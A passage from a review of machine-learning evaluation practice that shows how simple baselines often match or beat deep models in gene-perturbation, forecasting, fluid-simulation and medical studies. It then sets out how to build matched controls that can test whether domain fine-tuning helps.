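where y_A and y_B are the levels measured after changing each gene alone and y_0 is the level in untreated cells. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, although they had trained on 62 pairs and the formula uses none. Other error measures gave the same overall result.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, which are pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. None of the models was better at finding them than the no-change baseline. That baseline can find interactions because the joint effect was smaller than the sum in most of them, and a rule that always predicts no effect will flag the cases with the largest sums.

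For single genes that the models had never seen changed, the researchers used the mean and the linear model. The linear model is

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where Y holds the expression levels, G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each changed gene, W links the two and b is the mean. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either the linear model or the mean alone.

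#### A test of what pretraining contributed

Beating a simple formula shows that a model predicts well, but doesn't explain why. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues came closer to testing whether pretraining was the cause by putting the numbers that scGPT and scFoundation had learned for each gene into the linear model. If pretraining on millions of cells had taught those models how genes relate, the numbers should have improved the linear model's predictions. With them, the linear model beat the mean, but it did not consistently beat the version that calculated its numbers from the training data alone.

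A linear model consistently outperformed everything else when it took its description of the changed genes from experiments that altered genes in a different cell line. Domain data therefore helped in this case, but it had to show what happens when a gene changes, and most of the data used to train the foundation models didn't.

#### Baselines in the original papers

The developers of these models had included some baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it with a no-change rule, a linear method based on gene networks, and an earlier deep learning model called CPA. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that CPA was not designed to predict the effects of unseen gene changes. They add that the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any unseen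 gene, which made it easy to beat.

Their own comparison was careful. They asked each model's developers to check the code, and when a correction from CPA's developers made CPA perform worse, they kept the better-performing version. They acknowledge using only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions independently. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), all at the drug company Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning models. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. The mean over treated cells scored higher than all three models on all ten, using the standard correlation measure for unseen single genes.

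### The dispute over metrics

Viñas Torné and colleagues also explain why the mean does so well. The standard measure is the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from untreated cells. If almost any gene change stresses cells in the same way, a model can score highly by predicting that shared reaction every time. In one dataset, 46% of treated cells were in the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. The mean captures such differences without any information about which gene changed.

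Squared error can also favour a prediction that misses every effect. In an invented example, a gene change affects 10 of 1,000 genes by 2 units each. Predicting no change gives an average squared error of 0.04 (10 × 2² / 1,000). A model that identifies all ten effects but is off by 0.3 on every gene has an error of 0.09. Predicting no change scores better because it is exactly right for the 990 unaffected genes.

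Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, propose to correct this with a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²

where μᵢ and μ̂ᵢ are the actual and predicted expression of gene i, and the weight wᵢ is larger for genes that distinguish this change from the others. If all the weight in the invented example went to the ten affected genes, predicting no change would score 4 and the model would still score 0.09.

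They also propose a weighted score on which predicting the mean of all treated cells always scores below zero. The mean baseline's poor result is therefore built in, much as a model that always gives the most common answer has a lift of zero. A model still needs a smaller weighted error than the mean to score above zero, so this doesn't make the score unfair. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that training with such a measure improved several families of models, even on other measures.

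The most direct reply is *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint covering 14 datasets and 13 metrics. It attributes the earlier negative findings largely to poor metrics. Deep learning models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines on the metrics that best separate good predictions from useless ones, but they beat the additive baseline only "in some cases".

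The mean and the no-change rule ignore which gene has changed, so it is reasonable to suspect a metric that gives them good scores. But the additive baseline uses the measured effects of the two genes concerned, so its strong results are much harder to blame on the metric. A model meant to predict the effects of changing two genes together should have to beat it.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) respond in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, slides for a November 2025 workshop, by setting out the weaknesses of each measure, including those they had used. They accept that shared reactions inflate the mean's correlation. They also object that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out the negative examples, so a model could wrongly predict changes in other genes without lowering its score. The weights proposed by Mejia and colleagues reduce this problem but don't remove it, because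 unaffected genes still count, but only a little.

Larger comparisons have not settled the matter. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. When they compared expression levels directly, correlations exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, and small effects seemed easiest to predict because the cells had barely changed. When they compared changes in expression, larger effects were easier to predict. PerturbNet was best at identifying the affected genes, but no method consistently generalised to new cell types.

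*The Delta Gap* (November 2026) still found that a trivial linear baseline outperformed every deep learning variant it tested on one widely used collection. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that the question is still open and that researchers should choose metrics to suit the intended use.

In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) say that researchers have not explored simple baselines enough for the simpler task of predicting whether a gene's expression will rise or fall. They tested two, including a majority vote for each gene, which is this field's closest equivalent to the majority-class baseline.

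### Forecasters without their language models

A related dispute began in 2024 over forecasting time series, such as hourly electricity use. Several systems turn past data into a form that a language model can process, then convert the model's output into a forecast. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) either removed the language model from three popular systems or replaced it with a single small layer. They retrained each altered version and compared it with the original on 13 datasets, using two measures of error.

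In these 26 comparisons, a version without the language model had the lowest error 26 times for Time-LLM, 22 times for CALF and 19 times for OneFitsAll. These counts overstate the benefit of removing the language model, because each original was compared with three alternatives. If all four versions were equally good, one of the alternatives would come first about 19.5 times out of 26, so the OneFitsAll result is what one would expect if the language model made no difference. That is still a serious problem for a system built around a language model, especially as the simpler versions cut computing time by up to a factor of 1,000.

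Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, object that such tests were too small and mostly used data resembling the training data. They trained their own forecasters, built on GPT-2, on 55 datasets and compared a version with GPT-2's language training, a version with the same network starting from random values, and a version with no language model. They tested two designs on ten familiar datasets and seven new ones.

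The version with language training had the lowest error on 12 of the 17 datasets in each design. If the three versions were equally good, each would have the lowest error on about six. This is good evidence that a language model can help when a forecaster learns from many kinds of data, but it doesn't show that one helped the three systems Tan and colleagues tested, which learned from one dataset at a time.

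One of Qiu and colleagues' comparisons is weaker than it looks because its baseline, a network with random weights that can't change, is very poor. With the weights fixed, language training beat random weights on all 17 datasets, but so did using no language model. In the other design, where the network could learn, language training still won on 12 of 17. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, describes the evidence on both sides as mixed.

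### A count of weak baselines in fluid simulation

The largest count comes from research on the equations that describe moving fluids. Standard programs solve these equations approximately on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate but slower solution. Many papers claim that machine learning can solve them faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every such paper available by April 2023 that compared speeds. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard program, they judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline and 14 a strong one, with 2 doubtful.

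A baseline counted as weak if it broke either of two rules. Methods had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard program had to be an efficient one. Papers often broke the first rule by timing a learned solver against the very accurate program that had produced its training data. That program could also run much faster on a coarser grid, so the measured speedup could come from accepting lower accuracy rather than from using a learned solver.

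McGreivy and Hakim then reran the comparisons from ten of the papers with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard program now did better. One learned solver went from being 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower. Another, originally reported to be up to 1,000 times faster, was only 7 times faster.

The count depends on their judgement of which programs are efficient, although they explained each decision and gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. It also covers only fluids and related problems, and it is more than three years old.

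Later work has supported both sides. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, while *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) examines cases where a learned solver surpasses its training data. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) lists errors for 16 neural configurations and for ordinary simulation on coarse grids. After 80 steps, the best neural configuration had an error of 0.316, compared with 0.010 for simulation on a 64 by 64 grid.

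*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) retested earlier claims and included the time spent on training. A user would need about 16 million solutions before the time saved made up for the training time if only the time the network took to produce an answer is counted, and would never make it up if the whole procedure is counted.

### Which models medical studies name

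Nobody has made a comparable count for medical language models. The closest current figures come from *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, September 2026). They cover 11,628 records in PubMed, a database of medical research, and show which models the papers named, not which baselines were missing.

Models built for biomedicine, such as MedGemma and Meditron, made up 1.63% of 15,506 mentions between January 2023 and June 2026. Their share was 2.21% in the last quarter and never exceeded 2.6%. The number of model families named per quarter rose from 5 to 37, but nearly all the additions were general models.

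The 1.63% share is about 250 mentions, so at most about 250 of the 11,628 records name a medical model in the title or abstract. That is a rough upper limit on how many could feature a comparison between a medical model and its starting model there, and far fewer are likely to name both. Some papers may report the comparison only in the full text, which the count doesn't cover.

A missing baseline is harder to add later when a paper doesn't identify the exact model it tested, because other researchers can't be sure which model to use. Among records that named a model, 67.8% gave a version or another detail that identified the system under test. For randomised trials the figure was only 50%.

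The baselines that papers do include are also getting older. By the second quarter of 2026, the newest model that a paper named was on average about 18 months old. A specialised model that beats a general model of that age may not beat a current one.

### How correct numbers mislead

A paper can leave out the deciding baseline even if every figure it reports is correct. *OCCAM* (November 2026), which introduces a new cell model, gives its results both with and without simple baselines. Occam came first in 8 of 12 comparisons among five trained models, but in only 5 when four simple baselines were included. If the paper had reported only the first count, readers could not have known that a simple baseline did better in three of those eight.

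In one of the paper's tests, on an unfamiliar type of cell, the five models' average errors in predicting expression ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. These errors were all at least ten times the 0.014 error from predicting no change, which means using the average of untreated cells as the prediction. Without that baseline, a reader might conclude that the best model was usefully more accurate than the worst.

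In both examples, the missing baseline affects how to interpret the differences between methods as well as their individual scores. A method can rank first even when every method in the ranking has failed, though readers tend to assume that those near the top work. More test items or repeated runs would make one cell model's lead over another more certain, but they wouldn't show whether either model had learned anything useful.

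If a paper lacks a general-instruction control, its explanation for the trained model's lead over its starting model can be wrong, even when the model is excellent and the lead is real and large.

### Why researchers leave it out

Limited compute doesn't explain why the simplest baselines are missing, since finding the most common answer or averaging the training data takes seconds. A general-instruction control requires training, but Gorla and Puduppully's control needed only a small fraction of the training used for Tabula-8B. Compute is a more plausible explanation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though none of these audits measures how often it was the reason.

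There is better evidence that researchers don't always know which baseline to use, so an omission can be an honest oversight. McGreivy and Hakim write that machine learning researchers often lack expertise in fluid simulation, and that even specialists find it hard to predict which standard program will be fastest on a given problem. They base this on experience rather than a survey, but the gene studies provide an example. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues set out to test deep learning models against the simplest possible rules, yet added the mean as a baseline only after two other groups proposed it while their paper was in revision.

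Publication incentives have the most supporting evidence, although part of it is weaker than it seems. McGreivy and Hakim compared their 76 papers with 60 on another type of learned solver, which researchers generally know to be slower than standard programs. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned speed or the amount of computation required, compared with 8% in the second. McGreivy and Hakim take this as a sign that authors report good results and leave out bad ones.

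But much of the contrast between the two groups comes from how they were chosen. A paper could enter the first group only if it compared speeds, while the second group was a random sample. Only seven papers in the second group reported speed anywhere, and five of those (71%, not far from 80%) did so in the abstract. The remaining difference is that few papers on the slower solvers mention their speed at all, which fits selective reporting but could also mean that their authors were interested in something else.

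Other findings are harder to explain innocently. Three papers used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix, so the researchers evidently had the fairer comparison and chose not to feature it. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim also noticed that papers with strong baselines tended to claim smaller improvements. If journals and readers favour large improvements, weak baselines will spread even if nobody chooses them dishonestly.

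Leaderboard habits are a plausible explanation for the missing baseline but have less direct support. GEARS's developers compared it with CPA, and the papers on scGPT and scFoundation then used GEARS and CPA as comparison models. Once a field has a standard set of comparison models, a new paper can meet reviewers' expectations by beating them. Çelik and Purucker note that standard leaderboards for table prediction leave out language models, which would make a general model an unusual baseline there. Neither fact shows why the researchers chose their baselines.

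Some papers leave out the control because they ask a question other than whether domain training helps. A medical team that wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice has no reason to test the model it was built from. This may account for many of the PubMed records, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues say their data can't show whether access, cost, capability or convention explains why so few papers name medical models. Asking a different question justifies leaving out the control only if the paper doesn't then credit the domain training for the result.

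## How to build a control that can decide the claim

Researchers who want to credit domain training for a gain should design the control before they train anything, because someone who has already seen the specialised model's scores can easily choose a control that scores lower without meaning to.

### The claim and the starting model

A testable claim specifies the starting model, the domain data, the test and the smallest gain that would matter. For example, a paper could claim that training Llama 3-8B on a particular set of medical questions raises its MedQA accuracy by at least 3 points more than the same amount of training on general questions does. The claim that "medical training helps" is too vague to test because it leaves out these details.

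Every arm of the experiment (each separately trained version of the model) must start from the same weights. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) re-examined a method for adapting two pretrained models, BIOT and CBraMod, to detect epileptic seizures in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The method's developers had reported gains of 36.2 and 29.5 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. Johny and Sankoorikal found that, by default, the developers' released code started the unadapted model from its pretrained weights but the adapted model from random ones.

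When Johny and Sankoorikal started both models from the pretrained weights and changed how the code read their output, the gains were −0.6 and 0.01 points. They could not fully reproduce the published results, so the error may not explain all of the original gains.

### Control data

The control data should resemble the domain data in everything except the domain. General instructions are a good match for domain data made of requests and answers, but if the domain data is raw articles, the control should be raw text from another field.

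The next step is to search the control data for domain material and for examples of the task under test. For a table model, that means looking for rows of values as well as the word "table". Keyword searches can miss relevant examples, so someone should also read a random sample. If 300 sampled examples contain no domain material, such material probably makes up less than 1% of the set (with 95% confidence), though 1% of a set of 50,000 is still 500 examples.

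A stricter control keeps the prompts and changes only the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which studied training data that makes models misbehave, paired nearly every harmful dataset with such a control, matched on subject and format. Across 104 control models, the average shift in behaviour was close to zero (−0.023). But Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. A control that is harmless for most models can still change the score of a particular one, so researchers should run it on every starting model they make claims about.

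### Equal training and equal tuning

Both arms should receive the same number of examples, tokens and updates. Matching examples alone isn't enough, because answer lengths can differ widely. Two of the four sets of table instructions used in *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) have prompts of similar length, averaging 353 and 361 words, but the answers average 2 words in one set and 190 in the other. If both arms had the same number of examples and only the answers counted towards the training loss, one model would learn from about 85 times as much text as the other. When researchers can't match everything, they should match the answer tokens and report the remaining differences.

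The arms should also use the same training method, because LoRA and full fine-tuning may perform differently on some tasks. They performed about equally in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, where Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the brain activity of people watching the television series *Friends*. The models' predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.326 after LoRA and 0.323 after full fine-tuning.

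Tuning effort is the number of training settings that researchers try before choosing one. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, matters a great deal. *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng and Mihalcea, 2025) recommends rates about ten times higher for Phi 3 Small than for Mistral 7B. It also reports tests of three published table models whose developers used a higher learning rate than any it recommends. All three did worse than their starting models on a set of table tasks they had not been trained for. One of them, TableLLM, scored 18.4%, compared with 33.4% for its starting model.

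A single learning rate could favour one arm. The fair procedure is to try the same list of settings for each arm and choose each arm's best setting on practice questions that are not in the test. Johny and Sankoorikal did something similar when they trained the small classifiers that read each model's output. After they tried the same 30 settings for every arm, two apparent gains of about 21 points shrank.

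### Answers, prompts and scores

Both arms also need equal practice with the test's answer format. One way to provide this is to add a few hundred questions from outside the field, laid out like those in the test, to each arm's training data.

Deng and colleagues trained OLMo 7B, an open model, on one set of table instructions. The trained model scored 38.8% on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, in one of their tests and 6.7% in another. Mistral's scores fell from 47.4% to 23.8%, but Phi's barely changed. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it may be due to layout, since the prompts may have presented the tables differently in the two tests.

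The tester should choose a prompt separately for each model, trying the same number of candidate prompts for each, and then score each model on both its free answers and its choices among the permitted answers. The tester should also keep each model's result on every question, because paired comparisons require them.

### Uncertainty

Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. Ying and colleagues did this 15 times and concluded that correlations less than 0.00077 apart can't be reliably distinguished. LoRA's small lead over full fine-tuning was larger than that, so by their standard it was a real difference.

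Using different seeds doesn't help if the test itself is unrepresentative. On the seizure test, which covered only two patients, BIOT with random weights beat the pretrained version by 35.8 points. That advantage disappeared when Johny and Sankoorikal tested on five groups of patients in turn.

To show that two arms are equally good, researchers choose a margin in advance and check that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. Johny and Sankoorikal used a margin of 3 points, which they say has no clinical basis. Of their 18 comparisons, 12 met this standard and 6 remained unresolved.

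When two models score about the same on n questions, the interval extends in each direction by roughly

1.645 × √(d / n)

where d is again the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. With d at 20% and a margin of 3 points, a test needs at least 600 questions, even if the two models get exactly the same score.

### Four arms

The designs described so far compare a starting model with two separately trained copies. Adding a copy that receives both kinds of training makes it possible to measure how the two interact. With T for the accuracy of this fourth arm and invented figures throughout:

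| Arm | Added training | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| B | None | 40% |
| C | General instructions only | 55% |
| S | Domain data only | 60% |
| T | Both | 63% |

The effects, in percentage points, are:

- general instructions alone: C − B = 15
- domain data alone: S − B = 20
- domain data added to general instructions: T − C = 8
- general instructions added to domain data: T − S = 3
- interaction: T − C − S + B = −12

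The interaction is negative because the two kinds of training overlap. For instance, both may teach the model to give valid answers, which it needs to learn only once. If a model already follows instructions, domain data should add 8 points rather than 20.

An experiment with only two parallel branches can't reveal this. It measures B, C and S, and those three scores are compatible with very different values of T:

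| T (invented) | Domain data alone | Domain data added to general instructions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | +20 | +8 | −12 |
| 75% | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 84% | +20 | +29 | +9 |

In all three cases, a two-branch study would find that general instructions achieved 75% of the specialised model's gain, and might credit the domain data with the remaining 25%. Gorla and Puduppully reasoned this way when they credited 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement to general instructions and 31% to training on tables. They did not train a copy of Llama 3-8B on both tables and general instructions. Such a copy would have to score 74.4% (58.6 + 63.5 − 47.7) for the two effects to add up exactly.

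The fourth arm receives twice as much training as C or S, which could affect its score. A fifth arm trained on twice as many general instructions would show whether the extra training matters. The interaction also depends on how close the scores are to 100%, where there is little room for improvement, so a paper should report all four scores as well as the interaction.

*Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) comes close to this design. It compares an untrained model for rewriting search queries with versions trained on domain text, on examples of the task, and on both. The version trained on both did best, and the paper suggests that the two kinds of training complement each other. But "both" also comes first in every row of the invented table above, including the row where the effects overlap, so the ranking alone can't show that they do. The fine-tuning on task examples also taught query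 rewriting itself, not how to follow general instructions.

More often, researchers add one kind of training after the other. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Macedonian text and then on Macedonian instructions, which added 2 points on average (T − S). Without a model trained only on the instructions, nobody can tell whether the instructions alone would have added more.

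### A grid of twelve models

Deng and colleagues used a larger design to study table models. They trained three 7B models (Mistral, OLMo and Phi 3 Small) on each of four published sets of table instructions, then tested the 12 resulting models on 16 benchmarks. They trained all the weights for three passes through each set and used one learning rate throughout, after trying eight.

To compare the influence of the starting model with that of the training data, they averaged each model's scores on benchmarks outside its training data. They then fitted linear formulas to the 12 averages. R² is the proportion of the variation that a formula accounts for, and the starting model's share is

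½ × [R²(model) + R²(model and data) − R²(data)]

This averages the starting model's contribution when it enters the formula first and when it enters second. The result was 81.6% for the starting model and 13.8% for the training data. Deng and colleagues conclude that the choice of starting model matters most and that much of the progress on table leaderboards probably reflects stronger starting models.

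The shares depend heavily on which models are in the grid. With only Mistral and OLMo, the starting model's share falls to 35.6% and the data's rises to 53.6%. Phi had the highest average after training on each of the four datasets. In either pair that includes Phi, the starting model's share is above 84%.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Averaging the published scores over all 16 benchmarks gives:

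| Starting model | No table training | TableLlama data | TableLLM data | TableBench data | Table-GPT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.1 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.5 | 26.4 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 39.0 |
| Phi 3 Small | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 50.7 |

These averages mix several measures and include benchmarks that some models' training data covered. The Table-GPT data, for example, covers four of the 16 benchmarks. For the 12 trained models in this table, the same formula gives about 70% for the starting model and 27% for the data.

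Both versions of the data's share measure how much the four table datasets differ from one another, not how much training on tables helps. If each dataset had added exactly 20 points to every model, the share would be zero. The grid also has no arm trained on general instructions, although all three starting models already had instruction tuning.

The formula adds the two influences and has no term for an interaction between them, but the scores suggest that they did interact. Three of the four datasets lowered Mistral's average, while all four raised OLMo's and Phi's. On a test of whether two records describe the same beer, training on the TableLlama data took Mistral from 97.2 to 25.8 and OLMo from 50.5 to zero, but left Phi at about 95. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, states that the effect of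 the data depends on the starting model. Because the grid has only one trained model for each combination, it can't separate small interactions from chance, but the changes on the beer test look too large to be chance.

### A placebo adapter

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested whether a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, could learn to repair its code from records of past errors. İşcan preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the standard for success before the main runs. The test consisted of 40 programming tasks that were hard for the model.

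İşcan trained one LoRA adapter on 1,964 examples, each pairing a task and a failed program with the error the program caused. İşcan also trained a placebo adapter on the same errors, reassigned to the wrong tasks. Both adapters had rank 16 and received 491 updates with the same settings. The two sets of examples did not match exactly in length or wording.

Each version of the model had four attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the visible tests. İşcan would credit the error records only if the first adapter solved at least four more tasks than both the placebo and the model without an adapter.

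| Version | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Adapter trained on correctly matched errors | 8 |
| No adapter | 8 |
| Placebo adapter | 10 |

The adapter trained on real matches met neither requirement. İşcan also checked that the adapter was changing the model's output, so it had not simply failed to load.

İşcan stresses that the result doesn't show the error records were useless. The trained model and the model without an adapter each solved four tasks that the other did not, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points. In later attempts, all three versions also received the real error from their previous try, which may have reduced any advantage from the training.

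A placebo like this is a narrower test than a general-instruction control. It contains programming tasks and errors, so it can show whether the right pairing matters but not whether programming material does. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) made a similar placebo by shuffling a model's outputs among its inputs. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) shuffled a teacher's choices, and in a stricter version kept each word's count the same.

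Shuffled data can also teach a model to give wrong answers, which would make the placebo easy to beat. İşcan guards against this by requiring that the trained model also beat the model without an adapter.

### How to read the result

If the control matches the specialised model, with the whole interval inside the margin, the domain material was not needed for the gain on that test. The specialised model may still have learned a lot about the field that the test doesn't measure. If the scores are close but the interval is wide, as in İşcan's study, the result is inconclusive.

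If the control scores lower than the specialised model, the gap is evidence that the domain data helped, provided that the control gives valid answers and received equal tuning. Researchers can then add examples in the test's format to the control's training data and see whether the gap closes. These examples must not contain domain material, but Alpaca+Q's table rows did.

If the control performs worse than the starting model, training has probably damaged it, as happened with some copies of RoBERTa trained on text from the wrong field. The specialised model's lead over that control then exaggerates the benefit of domain training. Researchers should retrain the control, perhaps with a lower learning rate, and credit the domain data only if the specialised model also beats the starting model.

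The control can also beat the specialised model. If it does, domain training may have taught the model nothing useful for the test, or it may have taught the model about the field while weakening its ability to answer. The fourth arm (T) helps to distinguish these cases. If it scores well above the control (C), the domain data contained something useful that the specialised model could not express without general instructions.

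### Closed models

Outsiders can't train a control for a model if its developer releases neither the weights nor the starting model. They can still vary the answer format, change the number of solved examples or alter the facts in a question so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. Like the altered prompts for Centaur, these tests show what a model uses to answer, but they don't show which part of its training is responsible. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can train matched arms, although they may not know exactly how the service trains them.

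If the training data is public, researchers can also try it on an open model. Table-GPT is a closed model built from GPT-3.5, but its developers released training data. Deng and colleagues trained their three open models on this data. On the beer test, which the data covers, the open models scored 96 to 100, compared with 72.7 for Table-GPT. On a test of finding the right column, which they were not trained on, they scored 25% to 45%, compared with 71.3% for Table-GPT. Deng and colleagues attribute Table-GPT's lead on such unfamiliar tests to GPT-3.5 being a stronger model. Other models can therefore learn the beer task from the data, but how much the data improved GPT-3.5 is still unknown.

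### Should every paper include one?

Gorla and Puduppully recommend a table-free baseline, and suggest Alpaca or FLAN for it. They want further justification for any claim that a model reasons about tables if it does not "substantially outperform" this baseline. They don't say how large a lead is substantial, so researchers could disagree about whether Tabula-8B's 4.9 points would qualify.

The most obvious objection to making this a general rule is cost. Deng and colleagues needed 443 to 596 hours of graphics-processor time to train Phi 3 Small on a single dataset, and a fully matched control would need about as much again. But Deng and Mihalcea found that most of the improvement on table tasks came from the first 200 or so examples, so researchers could learn from small versions of each arm before running large ones. Johny and Sankoorikal's whole project, with many arms and repeated runs,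 cost about $4,856.

Researchers can avoid training a control by using the instruction-tuned version that many developers release alongside a base model. However, its instruction data may be secret, include domain material or be far larger than the domain dataset. It is useful as a first check, but too poorly matched to the specialised model to settle a close case.

A harder problem is that no control dataset is neutral. Every general collection includes some kinds of task and omits others, so one collection may prepare a model for a particular test much better than another does. Training controls on two or three collections and reporting the range of results would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of collection.

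The rule also doesn't suit every model. A system that can't follow written instructions needs a different control, such as shuffled data. If the starting model already has thorough instruction tuning, more of it may change little, and comparing the specialised model with the starting model could be enough once both have had equal exposure to the format.

It would be reasonable to require the control only of papers that credit domain data for a gain. Such a paper should report:

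- the score of every arm, the majority-class baseline and the share of valid answers, separately for each type of task
- the number of examples, tokens and updates in each arm, and the settings and prompts that the researchers tried
- how they searched the control data for domain material, and what they found
- the variation between training runs, and the margin they chose for calling two arms equal
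- each model's answer to every question, so that others can check the analysis
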